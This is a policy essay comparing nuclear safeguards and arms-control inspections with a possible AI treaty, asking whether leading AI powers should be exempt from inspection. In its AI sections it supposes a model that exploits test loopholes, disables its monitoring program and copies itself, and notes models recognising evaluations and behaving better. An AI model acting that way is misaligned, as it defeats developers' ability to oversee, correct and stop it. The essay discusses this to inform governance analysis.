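Standard times help most with planning, because two groups that start from the same facts should now produce similar plans. They help less with drawing the overall conclusion about a country, because someone still has to decide whether a government has explained a strange sample well enough, and reasonable experts could disagree.

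Relying on outside information is also a weakness, since a country with powerful enemies will probably face more allegations than one without. But an inspectorate that ignored such information could check only what a country chose to declare, as was once the case in Iraq. The best protection is probably to treat an allegation as a reason to investigate, and to rely on what inspectors can confirm for themselves.

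The governments on the Board, not the inspectors, make the most openly political decisions. The Board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006 but had not reported South Korea over the experiments it admitted in 2004, and Iran has complained of a double standard. The cases differed greatly in scale. South Korean scientists had enriched about 200 milligrams of uranium, while Iran had concealed a large programme for many years. Even so, a better method of planning inspections would not have taken politics out of either decision.

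### Why intent still matters

Inspectors don't divide most of their time according to who they think wants a bomb, but safeguards still depend on an assumption about intent. Their stated objective is to detect diversion in time and to deter it through the risk of early detection. Deterrence can only work on someone making a decision, in this case a government considering whether to break its promise.

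A national regulator mainly has to worry about a careless or dishonest plant manager. An IAEA inspector also has to consider that the manager, the regulator and the ministry may be lying together. The IAEA therefore takes its own measurements and uses its own seals and cameras, even in countries whose regulators have excellent reputations.

The assumption covers every government that has made the promise, because any of them might change its mind. Sweden did serious work towards a nuclear weapon in the 1950s and 1960s before giving up the idea. Few people worry about Sweden now, but inspectors still spent 79 person-days there in 2018. Regular inspection gives neighbouring countries some evidence, beyond Sweden's word, that its policy hasn't changed.

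Because inspectors look for broken promises, many dangers also fall outside their job. A reactor with a serious design fault can pass a safeguards inspection as long as all its fuel is accounted for. If thieves took plutonium from a store, the loss should show up in the accounts and the government would have to report it, but guarding the store is the government's responsibility.

In countries under full safeguards, inspectors concentrate on the material that a government could turn into a weapon most quickly. This priority doesn't extend to plutonium in a Russian or Chinese store that hasn't been selected for inspection, even though it could go into a weapon just as quickly. Focusing on material works reasonably well for plutonium, which stays in its store unless somebody moves it, but it may work less well for AI systems that can act without anyone intending harm.

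## Have states that keep their weapons ever been inspected?

States that keep their weapons have been inspected, sometimes much more closely than the IAEA inspects them now. American and Soviet inspectors lived beside missile factories in each other's countries, and international inspectors watched the United States and Russia destroy their chemical weapons. These inspections took place under other treaties, in which the strong states had promised to give something up. Attempts to open military nuclear material to inspectors have been less successful, although the United States has let inspectors see some of its surplus material since 1994.

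### Surplus material from American weapons

When the Cold War ended, the United States was dismantling thousands of warheads and had far more plutonium and highly enriched uranium than it needed. In September 1993 President Bill Clinton announced that the surplus would go under IAEA safeguards. The Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation says the aim was to show that the dismantling was open and irreversible, and that the United States was committed to the NPT.

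Inspectors began inspecting highly enriched uranium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, in September 1994 and plutonium at Hanford, Washington State, that December, according to *Implementation of International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards*. The material was in forms that revealed nothing about weapon design, so the inspectors could use their ordinary methods. Whitworth's *Implementation of International Inspections in the United States* reports that about 12 tonnes went under safeguards at Oak Ridge, Hanford and Rocky Flats, a weapons site near Denver. In 1996 the United States offered another 26 tonnes. Inspectors also visited a plant in Lynchburg, Virginia, that had diluted 50 tonnes of highly enriched uranium by June 2006. The diluted uranium would have to be enriched again before anyone could use it in a weapon.

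These visits outnumber the IAEA's inspections of American civil industry. White-Horton and Lane, in *IAEA Domestic Inspections in the US*, count 209 inspections at 14 American facilities from 1981 to 1990, and more than 600 at five Department of Energy sites between 1994 and about 2017. Roughly three-quarters of these inspections therefore took place at sites with surplus military material, although the agreement was meant to reassure commercial rivals. The count overstates the inspection effort in the later period a little, because sealed vaults are quick to inspect.

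The 1993 offer did not bind the United States. Shea points out in *The Trilateral Initiative* that the country could have withdrawn the material at will, since it had submitted the material under the voluntary offer agreement. The number of inspected sites also fell as the Department of Energy moved its plutonium to the K-Area vault at Savannah River. Inspectors made their last visit to Hanford in 2007 and to Oak Ridge in 2009.

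Most of the surplus plutonium never reached inspectors. The United States has pledged not to use 49.4 tonnes of separated plutonium for military purposes, but IPFM's *Countries* explains that most of it is still in weapons, weapon parts or other forms with secret characteristics. Inspectors who measured a warhead's plutonium core in the usual way would learn how much plutonium the design needs and the plutonium's exact composition. Revealing that could break the American promise under the NPT not to help other countries get nuclear weapons.

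### Checking plutonium without seeing it

In 1996 Russia proposed a joint effort to find a way to inspect surplus weapons material without revealing its secret features. American, Russian and IAEA experts worked on this plan, called the Trilateral Initiative, for six years.

Shea, who ran the IAEA's office for the initiative, describes four levels of ambition that the experts considered. The lowest was to accept only material that no longer had any classified properties. The highest was to follow warheads from the moment crews took them off their missiles. The experts settled on accepting plutonium in classified forms without trying to prove that it came from warheads. Inspectors would not know whether a container held a warhead core or a lump of the same grade of metal.

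*Verification Is Possible* (Mayhew, 2021) says the inspectors wanted to know whether each container held plutonium, whether it was weapons-grade, and whether there was more of it than an agreed minimum. Under an arrangement called an information barrier, instruments would take full measurements inside a closed box, and a computer would compare the results with reference values that weren't secret. The inspectors would see only a green light for yes or a red light for no.

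The instruments would answer the question about mass indirectly. Plutonium-240 gives off neutrons at a known rate, so counting neutrons shows how much of that isotope is present. Gamma rays show the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239. Suppose the neutrons point to 240 grams of plutonium-240 and the ratio is 0.06:

240 g ÷ 0.06 = 4,000 g of plutonium-239

The object therefore contains about 4.2 kg of plutonium. It counts as weapons-grade because it has at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240. If the agreed minimum for that store is 2 kg, the inspectors see three green lights but not the measurements behind them.

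The experts also had to decide how many containers to test. They assumed that cheating would matter strategically if it involved about 1 percent of the stock. Suppose a store has 10,000 containers and 100 of them are dummies. The chance of testing 300 containers at random and missing every dummy is about:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

So the inspectors would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one dummy by testing 3 percent of the containers. This is a much looser target than the IAEA uses elsewhere. One percent of a 34-tonne stock is 340 kg, or more than 40 significant quantities, while inspectors in Japan try to detect the loss of one. But it is a reasonable target for a country that already has thousands of warheads, since a few more would barely change the military balance.

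The Trilateral Initiative's legal terms were much stricter than those of a voluntary offer agreement. According to Shea's *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* (2001), each country would decide which material to submit, but it could not then change its mind, and inspection would be compulsory. The IAEA considered adding these terms to the existing voluntary agreements as protocols, but decided against it, partly because the result might look like a special favour to the nuclear-weapon states.

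The hardest problem was making sure the inspection equipment could be trusted. Each country insisted that equipment used on its territory be made there and cleared by its own security officials, so a dishonest host could build a machine that always gave a passing result. The IAEA planned to test the machines with plutonium samples, some of which should pass and others fail, but in 2001 Shea still called authenticating the equipment the agency's most challenging task.

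The initiative ended in September 2002, when the three parties declared it complete. Their experts reported finding no technical problem that would prevent inspection, and they had essentially agreed on arrangements for two stores, Mayak in Russia and K-Area in the United States. By then both countries had new presidents. Shea writes that the Bush administration rejected a disarmament agenda that included the initiative, and that Putin's government was less supportive than its predecessor. In a later conference abstract, Shea said the two administrations had decided to "call it a success, and walk away".

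Cost was probably not the main reason, since Mayhew reports an unofficial estimate of only $10 million a year. Mayhew also notes that the parties had not agreed when material could leave inspection, for instance after dilution, or how the IAEA would confirm that the equipment was genuine. American and Russian laboratories kept working on the box and had demonstrated a prototype by 2010. It satisfied Russian security officials, but the IAEA would still have to authenticate it. The initiative had therefore shown that the method could work, but had not produced a machine that all three parties trusted.

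### The plutonium disposition agreement

A separate agreement drew attention away from the Trilateral Initiative. In 2000 the United States and Russia signed the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement, in which each agreed to dispose of at least 34 tonnes of weapons-grade plutonium, or about 4,250 significant quantities. The *2000 Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement as amended by the 2010 Protocol* (US State Department, 2010) allowed each country to inspect the other's work and required it to accept inspection of its own.

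The plan was to turn the plutonium into reactor fuel and use it to generate electricity. Inspection would begin when the plutonium reached a fuel factory in a form that revealed no secrets. Operators could disguise the original composition of the weapons plutonium by mixing in other plutonium weighing up to 12 percent as much. The plutonium would count towards the 34 tonnes only after the fuel had been through a reactor and the other country had confirmed that it met agreed standards.

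Russia intended to use two fast reactors, which can make weapons plutonium as well as consume it. It therefore agreed to remove the uranium blanket around one reactor's core and to run the other so that it consumed more plutonium than it produced. Each country also aimed to dispose of at least 1.3 tonnes a year, a rate that would finish the job in about 26 years.

The two governments were supposed to bring in the IAEA early, and its checks could replace their own if both agreed. They never inspected each other's plutonium under the agreement.

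The immediate dispute was over how to dispose of the plutonium. The American fuel factory became so expensive that the United States decided to dilute its plutonium and bury it instead. Russia objected that the United States could recover diluted plutonium later, whereas using it in a reactor would change its mix of isotopes. The agreement allowed other methods only if both countries consented in writing. In October 2016 Russia suspended its participation, citing "unfriendly actions" by the United States.

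According to ExchangeMonitor's *Russia, U.S. Have Not Violated Plutonium Disposal Agreement, State Dept. Says* (2018), the US State Department maintained that neither country had violated the agreement, although both were missing a non-binding target to start disposal in 2018. That position was defensible while burying the 34 tonnes was only a plan. But Russia had a fair complaint, because the United States had settled on the change without first getting the Russian consent it needed.

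Russia's parliament approved withdrawal in October 2025, and Putin signed the law on the 27th. IPFM's *Russia withdraws from the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement* (2025) argues that the agreement had never legally taken effect, because Russia never officially published its law of ratification, but the US State Department's *Treaties and Other International Acts Series 11-713.1* gives 13 July 2011 as the date it entered into force. A 2016 Russian presidential decree forbids military use of the plutonium and still seems to apply, but Putin could cancel it, and no foreign inspector checks whether Russia obeys it.

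The United States has since dropped most of the burial plan too. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to halt it, except where the department had legal obligations to South Carolina. Clarke (2026) reports in *U.S. Selects Companies for Controversial Plutonium Transfer* that in June 2026 the department chose five companies to negotiate with over using surplus weapons plutonium as reactor fuel. The department has about 20 tons to offer. The IAEA could inspect the companies' plants only if the United States put them on its eligible list.

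### A treaty to stop making weapons material

A fissile material cut-off treaty would ban the production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. Non-nuclear-weapon states have already accepted that ban and the inspections that go with it. The new duties would therefore fall mainly on the five nuclear-weapon states and on India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan, as NTI's *Proposed Fissile Material (Cut-off) Treaty (FMCT)* explains.

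Inspectors would concentrate on enrichment and reprocessing plants. SIPRI, a Swedish research institute, divides their work into checking that closed plants stay closed, checking that working plants produce only for permitted purposes, and looking for hidden plants. China could no longer keep a reprocessing plant out of inspection by leaving it off a list. If China separated plutonium for a weapon there, it would be breaking a treaty, so the argument that inspectors have nothing to verify at the plant would no longer hold.

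The cost would depend on how many other facilities inspectors visit. In 2010, Bruno Pellaud, who ran IAEA safeguards in the 1990s, estimated the yearly cost of three options. IPFM has summarised his estimates.

| Coverage | Facilities | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment and reprocessing plants, and places with separated material | 195 | $90 million |
| The same, plus large nuclear plants, reactors and spent fuel | 645 | $120 million |
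| Comprehensive | 995 | $140 million |

The smallest option covers a fifth of the facilities but would cost nearly two-thirds as much as the full system, because the most sensitive plants need the most inspection. Adding the other 800 facilities would cost only $50 million a year. The full system would cost about as much as the IAEA was already spending on safeguards, so governments would face doubling the budget, a prospect they also faced in 1970.

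In June 1964, before the NPT existed, the United States gave the disarmament committee in Geneva a paper on inspecting the nuclear powers under a production ban. The United Nations General Assembly called for a verifiable treaty in December 1993. All the NPT's parties endorsed negotiations in 1995 and 2000, but the negotiations have never begun.

The main obstacle is disagreement over existing stocks. Pakistan argues that a ban on new production alone would "lock in the advantage of those with the larger stockpiles", mainly India. The Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva body that would negotiate the treaty, works by consensus, so Pakistan has been able to block discussion there, with backing from China, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

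Pakistan's objection is easier to understand given that a ban on new production would limit it more than the United States. The United States stopped making highly enriched uranium for weapons in 1964 and shut its last plutonium production reactors in 1987. It could accept a ban and keep every warhead it has, while Pakistan is still building up its stock. Mian and von Hippel (2015) say that capping the build-up in South Asia is a major incentive for the five nuclear-weapon states and for countries without weapons.

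The United States has not always wanted inspections. In 2006 the Bush administration proposed a treaty banning the production of fissile material for weapons, but with no verification, because it believed that inspectors could not verify a ban effectively. IPFM's *A Fissile Material (Cut-Off) Treaty* (2009), an alternative draft, would have had the IAEA verify the ban and required countries to declare fissile material in civil use, surplus to military needs or set aside for military reactors. No government has had to choose between these approaches in a real negotiation.

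### Missile treaties between rivals

The United States and the Soviet Union made far more progress when they inspected each other. Their first arms treaties, in the 1970s, relied on satellites, which could count missile silos and submarines but not see inside a factory. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how later treaties added declarations and visits by the other side's inspectors.

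The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. The Soviet factory at Votkinsk had assembled one of the banned missiles, the SS-20, and would continue making the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile with a very similar first stage. A satellite photograph of a sealed canister leaving the factory could not show which missile was inside.

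Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari recount in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* that thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years. They watched the traffic leaving the gate and could measure any vehicle big enough to carry a banned missile. They could also have a few canisters opened each year. Soviet inspectors did the same job at a plant in Utah that had made rocket motors for a banned American missile. Neither country had to trust an outside organisation with its secrets, and each could retaliate if the other obstructed its inspectors.

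The New START treaty, in force from 2011, let the United States and Russia each keep up to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads, under its counting rules. Inspectors could choose a missile at a base, and the host would remove the nose cone and show them the warheads under covers, so they could count the objects without seeing their design. Each country could make up to 18 inspections a year. By comparison, in 2018, with the treaty in full operation, the IAEA inspected American plants four times and Russian plants once.

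Baker finds that the systems used to verify INF, New START and the earlier START treaty had no known major failures. This is good evidence, but a successful violation might still be secret. Some of the credit also belongs to national intelligence rather than inspectors. More than ten years after INF inspections ended, the United States relied on its own intelligence when it accused Russia of developing a missile that the treaty banned. The United States left the treaty in 2019.

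New START's inspections ended before the treaty expired. The United States and Russia stopped visits in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia refused to resume them in 2022, after it invaded Ukraine. *New New START or New Finish?* (Lewis and Stein, 2022) raised the question of how inspectors could work during a war that set the two governments so sharply against each other. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023 but said it would respect the limits.

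New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the United States and Russia without a limit on their long-range nuclear forces for the first time in decades (Lewis and Stein, 2026, *(Just Like) New START is Over*). Russia had offered to keep the limits for a time. According to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), Washington declined because it wanted a better agreement that included China. Talks on a replacement had not started by late September, when a Kremlin spokesman said they should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

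The Russian offer would have kept a ceiling on warheads, but a ceiling does little to build confidence if nobody can visit the missiles. The United States would still have had its satellites and intelligence agencies, but it could not have looked under a missile's nose cone to count the warheads.

### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, shows that powerful countries can also accept inspectors from an international organisation. It bans chemical weapons for every member and recognises no class of states that may keep them. Countries with stockpiles had to declare them and destroy them under the supervision of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

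Eight countries declared stockpiles of chemical weapons, totalling about 72,000 tonnes. The United States and Russia had more than nine-tenths of that total. Inspectors checked the declared weapons, sealed the stores, and stayed at the destruction plants while the plants were operating. They compared what went into each plant with what its operators destroyed, to make sure nobody removed any weapons in between.

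While these plants were running, they took up most of the OPCW inspectors' working days because inspectors were there continuously. Six inspectors at one plant for a year can put in up to 2,190 inspector-days, more than five times what the IAEA spent inspecting all five nuclear-weapon states in 2018. The countries with the most chemical weapons were therefore inspected the most, which is the reverse of how nuclear safeguards treat countries with nuclear weapons.

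Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2017 and the United States in 2023. The OPCW's roughly 100 inspectors have since shifted towards inspecting civilian chemical plants, which the convention also covers to stop countries from making new weapons.

The 1998 US law that implements the convention still lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, and it does not allow inspectors to send samples abroad for analysis. Other countries could copy both restrictions. The convention also lets any member demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member's territory, but no government has ever done so.

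Inspection of declared stockpiles also left room for hidden ones. In March 2018, less than six months after the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed everything it had declared, somebody poisoned a former Russian spy and his daughter with a nerve agent in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. Inspectors had seen Russia destroy some 40,000 tonnes of weapons, which was still an achievement, but they could not tell what Russia might have left out of its declaration.

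### What the treaty databases add

In 2026, two teams looked for wider patterns in the Arms Control Agreement Database, compiled by the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in Sweden. Both hoped to find lessons for a future AI treaty.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. They sorted the mechanisms by who inspects: the parties themselves, a new organisation set up by the treaty, or an existing one.

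In treaties between two countries, the parties did their own inspecting in 95 percent of cases, and an organisation did it in 4.9 percent. In treaties with more members, an organisation did it in 47.4 percent. These percentages fit 3 of 61 bilateral mechanisms and 18 of 38 multilateral ones, so the difference is large even though the counts are small. About half of the multilateral mechanisms left inspection to the member states. Under the 1959 Antarctic Treaty, for example, governments send their own observers to one another's bases.

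The difference arises because two countries can arrange visits to each other fairly easily, while a hundred countries would need thousands of separate arrangements without a common inspectorate. Such an inspectorate's findings are also harder to dismiss as one rival's accusation against another.

The team found that only bilateral treaties protected each side's ability to monitor the other. Ten clauses forbade interference with the other side's satellites and similar monitoring, and seven banned deliberate concealment. This is unsurprising, because few countries had such satellites during the Cold War. But it suggests that the superpowers' inspectors worked alongside strong national intelligence, which most members of a worldwide treaty would lack.

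The other analysis came from a hackathon team that coded 128 agreements for access (the authority to see and inspect), recourse (the ability to challenge a finding) and burden (the work of reporting and complying). Access and burden rose together, but recourse increased less. Bilateral agreements tended to have more inspection and heavier duties, while multilateral ones tended to have weaker inspection powers but gave members more room for consultation.

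Access and burden are linked partly by definition, since giving one country the right to inspect a factory obliges another to let the inspectors in. The coding also doesn't show who carries the burden. Under the INF Treaty the two countries inspected each other, whereas under the NPT most of the burden falls on countries without nuclear weapons. The team noted that the NPT looks almost mild when coded this way, so it also used historical judgement to ask whether countries had freely consented and whether they could bear the consequences of leaving.

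Both projects were done quickly, and both count the provisions in treaties, not how often they were used. A provision for challenge inspections that no government has ever requested can therefore count as much as the thirteen years of inspections at Votkinsk. The finding about who inspects whom is the more reliable of the two, because it depends less on the coders' judgement.

### A limit and a rival

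Strong states accepted the most intrusive inspections when they had agreed to a limit and wanted to know whether a rival was keeping to it. American leaders admitted Soviet inspectors to Utah because they wanted their own inspectors at Votkinsk, not because they wanted to reassure third countries.

All five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) have weapons secrets to protect, and all belong to the Chemical Weapons Convention. But only the United States and Russia have accepted treaty limits on the size of their nuclear forces, and only they have let foreign inspectors check their own missiles against such limits. Britain did let Soviet inspectors into two of its air bases under the INF Treaty, because American missiles were based or planned there.

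The American surplus shows that a country may also accept some inspection without a rival's promise in return. Clinton wanted to demonstrate good faith, and a substantial number of inspections followed, more than 600. But the United States chose the material and could take it back, and the inspections dwindled to a single vault. The chemical weapons case shows that rivals don't have to inspect each other. Washington and Moscow could each rely on the OPCW, as long as it also inspected the other's plants.

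However, a limit and a rival are not enough to ensure that inspections start or continue. The plutonium agreement had both, but inspectors never started work. New START had both for fifteen years, but the pandemic stopped its inspections in 2020. Russia refused to resume them in 2022, when relations were at their worst and each side had most reason to want them. The IAEA's very light inspections lasted longer, and in 2022 it still had one Russian store and one American store under safeguards.

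## Does the case for exempting the nuclear powers carry over to AI?

The case for exempting the nuclear powers carries over only partly to AI. Exempting the leading AI countries makes some sense for dangers that come from the technology spreading to new users. But loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' wishes and they cannot reliably stop or correct it, would probably happen first in the countries with the most capable systems, so exempting them makes little sense for that danger.

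The case for the nuclear exemption has three premises:

- The NPT accepts that five countries have nuclear weapons, so inspectors would prove nothing by finding weapons material there.
- Inspectors are trying to catch a government that has decided to break its promise not to make weapons, and the five have made no such promise.
- Deterrence and separate arms treaties deal with the weapons that the five already have.

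### Where frontier AI and its chips are

No treaty recognizes any country as a legitimate holder of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. But a few companies in two countries have most of the resources needed to build it.

Developers need an enormous amount of computing capacity, or compute, to train and run these models. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips that China makes itself. It also estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

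China is a distant second in hardware. Analysts often measure compute in equivalents of the H100, a widely used chip from the American company Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts one of China's largest AI data centres at 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Chinese models are closer to American ones in capability than the hardware would suggest. By Epoch AI's measure, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, but Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average and never by more than fourteen. Associated Press' *China closes AI technology gap with the U.S* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world soon after its release in July. The gap looks larger on some tasks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*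 (2026), from the British and American government institutes that test AI models, found K3 significantly worse at hacking than the newest frontier models.

If an AI treaty exempted the United States and China, inspectors would have no access to about 82 percent of the world's AI compute or to any of the most capable models. Similarly, at least four-fifths of the world's separated plutonium is outside nuclear safeguards.

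Deciding which countries to exempt would be harder for AI. The NPT could use a cut-off date because a nuclear explosion is unmistakable and even a crude bomb changes a country's strategic position. AI has no such threshold. Suppose a treaty signed in December 2025 had exempted every country with a model as good as GPT-5.2, which the American company OpenAI had just released. The United States would have qualified and China probably would not. But CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released the following June, had similar overall capabilities. Z.ai also put it online for anyone to download, so within about six months the treaty's dividing line would have meant very little.

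A treaty could instead base the exemption on compute, because chips are physical and China will struggle to catch up. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading AI chip maker, to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory chips. But this would exempt countries simply for having the most chips. The nuclear powers at least already had their weapons in 1968, whereas the most powerful AI systems don't exist yet, so governments can still set conditions for anyone who wants to build them.

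### An accident without a broken promise

Developers can lose control of a model without anyone intending harm. They train it partly by rewarding answers and actions that score well on tests. They can see the scores but cannot directly check what goals the model has learned. If the tests have a loophole, the model may learn to exploit it instead of doing what the developers wanted.

A flaw like this may do little damage while the model only answers questions. Suppose the company then lets it write software, run experiments and help to train its successor. The model has learned to put finishing a task ahead of respecting restrictions, so it finds a way round any security control that blocks its work. It might switch off the program that monitors it or copy itself to another computer, and by the time the staff notice, they may not know how many copies exist.

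In 2026 several leading developers disclosed that their models had entered real outside systems during security tests.

If inspectors applied nuclear methods to that company's data centre, they would count the chips, check the seals, and compare the electricity use with the company's records. Every chip would be where the company said it was, doing the work the company declared. The inspectors would correctly find no diversion, even though the dangerous model was running on those same chips.

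Nuclear policy treats accidents separately from the diversion of nuclear material. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986 in the Soviet Union, a nuclear-weapon state, without anyone diverting material, and the fallout crossed many borders. Governments later adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety to help prevent such accidents. It is a weak model for AI inspection because it relies on countries reviewing one another's reports and gives no one a right to inspect. But it sets the same duties for civil power reactors in all its member countries, including the five nuclear-weapon states.

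An AI regime that exempted the leaders would have a worse blind spot than nuclear safeguards do, because a dangerous new ability will usually appear first in the most capable models. The followers trail the leaders by seven months on average, so inspectors who could visit only the followers would find such an ability about that long after it first appeared. Inspecting the followers would still have some value, since a careless one could lose control of a weaker model, but it would be a poor way to get early warning.

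Inspectors admitted to the leading AI companies might still miss dangerous capabilities. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, notes that nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes, while AI capabilities have no physical equivalent. A test can show that a model has a dangerous capability, but it cannot prove that the model lacks one. Rost also cites research in which models recognised tests with up to 80 percent accuracy, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. Inspectors might do better to check a company's precautions, such as whether it investigated warning signs and whether its staff could shut the model down.

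Intent still matters in AI, because a government could order a company to hide a failed safety test, or use a powerful model against its rivals or its own citizens. Inspectors would have to look for deliberate concealment as well as honest mistakes. But a leading state could promise to meet certain safety standards while keeping its most capable models, which would give inspectors something definite to verify.

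### Deterrence and separate treaties

Deterrence helps restrain the nuclear powers because their leaders expect retaliation if they use their weapons. The threat of retaliation cannot directly prevent accidents, because nobody chooses to have one, so it can only make governments more careful beforehand.

Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, suggest making countries responsible for what their companies do, as the Outer Space Treaty does for activities in space. This could work for a limited accident that investigators can trace, such as a model shutting down a foreign hospital network. A government that expected to pay for the damage would have a reason to regulate its developers. But the prospect of paying does less to prevent a disaster too large for anyone to pay for, or one in which investigators cannot tell whose model caused it.

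The United States and China have no treaty limiting frontier AI. The nuclear exemption, agreed in 1968, also predated the first treaties limiting the superpowers' long-range forces, which came in 1972, so a defender of exemption could argue that a treaty need not come first. But the superpowers already deterred each other with those forces in 1968, and AI has no equally reliable restraint while governments negotiate.

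Klyman and Piliero do find useful precedents for smaller agreements. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other of dangerous manoeuvres at sea, and AI powers could similarly give notice of serious incidents or large training runs. The United States also shared the technology behind permissive action links, coded locks that prevent the unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, because locks on Soviet weapons made Americans safer too. Two AI rivals could share a method for keeping models under control for the same reason. Such agreements might eventually replace some international inspection of the leading AI powers, but they are a reason to exempt those powers only once they exist and work.

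### Rules aimed at newcomers

The exemption makes more sense when the danger is misuse. A terrorist group might use AI to plan an attack, or a small state might use it to break into a neighbour's power grid. These dangers grow as more people get capable models, so it is reasonable to pay special attention to new users and developers.

AI models spread quickly because some companies publish their weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Anyone with enough hardware can download, run and change these models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that from January to May 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by about four months overall. In October the gap for hacking was six to seven months.

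AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that open-weight models trailed the frontier by four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The British institute tested models on 70 short hacking tasks and in simulated networks. One simulation was a 32-step attack on a company that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, an open model, got about as far as a leading American model released less than seven months earlier. Neither finding shows whether open models will match the large jump that closed models made in April 2026.

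The costs are low. AISI estimated that a full attempt at such an attack cost about $85 with the American model and $46 with GLM-5.2. An attempt with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, cost $1.19 but got less far. In a separate study, Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update, at roughly $1,000 each.

A company that keeps its weights private can ban a user, watch for suspicious requests or withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, it permanently loses those options, and users can remove the model's training to refuse harmful requests. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models CAISI compared it with. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reports that the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five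 English-speaking countries, warned in April that AI able to cripple governments and businesses was months away.

Newcomers could also build dangerous models of their own. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's AI compute at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. If 18 percent of that is outside the United States and China, other countries have:

17.1 million × 0.18 ≈ 3.1 million H100-equivalents

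This is more than twice the capacity of Colossus 2, though it is scattered among many countries and owners. A developer might use a country with no AI regulator to train a model that it could not lawfully train at home. International inspectors with a small budget could reasonably visit such a country before one that already supervises its developers well.

But most of the spread begins in the leading countries. GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Kimi K3 all came from Chinese companies. If a treaty exempted China, inspectors could not visit the companies that decide whether to publish such models. They might instead have to search for copies in Peru or Kenya, where somebody could run one on an ordinary computer. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched frontier performance within a year.

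Theft raises the same difficulty. If criminals copy an unreleased model from an American company, inspectors would have needed to check the company's own servers before the theft to be useful.

Even the NPT requires the nuclear powers to do some things to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. An AI treaty meant to limit the spread of dangerous models would need to place similar duties on the leading states, covering security and the release of such models, and include some way to check compliance. The risk of spread therefore justifies stricter rules for newcomers in some areas, but not leaving the leading states uninspected.

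### Critics of the nuclear comparison

Some experts think nuclear safeguards are the wrong model for AI, partly for reasons that have little to do with exemptions. Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, argued that nobody had shown a credible way AI could destroy the world, and that governments act together only after they agree on a threat. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, also saw no hard scientific evidence of a catastrophic risk.

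Both articles date from June 2023, when models were far less capable and rarely acted on their own. The evidence for some steps towards a catastrophe is stronger now, though people still disagree about how likely one is. Doubt about the danger weakens the case for any AI inspectorate, so it doesn't justify inspecting Brazil while exempting the United States.

The objection that AI has no equivalent of plutonium matters more here. Afina and Lewis note that nuclear inspectors can detect tiny traces of weapons material, whereas AI is mostly software. Horowitz and Kahn, in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), compare the nuclear regime to an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that others cannot get elsewhere. Other countries benefit from the nuclear powers' special position if those powers help keep weapons material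 scarce. If the leading AI countries cannot stop AI from spreading, other countries gain less from exempting them.

Chips are AI's nearest equivalent to plutonium, but the controls on them are imperfect. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved chips equivalent to about 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's AI compute, although the figure could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The controls are still better than none. According to Stanford HAI, a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, so governments have some power over who can train the largest models. But once a model exists, governments have much less power over who can copy it.

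Klyman and Piliero object that AI has no equivalent of the line between civil and military nuclear programmes. They overstate how clear the nuclear line is, since France and Japan both built reprocessing plants for civil fuel. But their objection is a serious problem for copying the voluntary offer agreements, which rely on civil and military plants being separate. A student might use an AI model for homework while an air force uses the same model, in the same data centre, for targeting. A national security exclusion could then cover the whole data centre, leaving the state almost nothing to offer for inspection.

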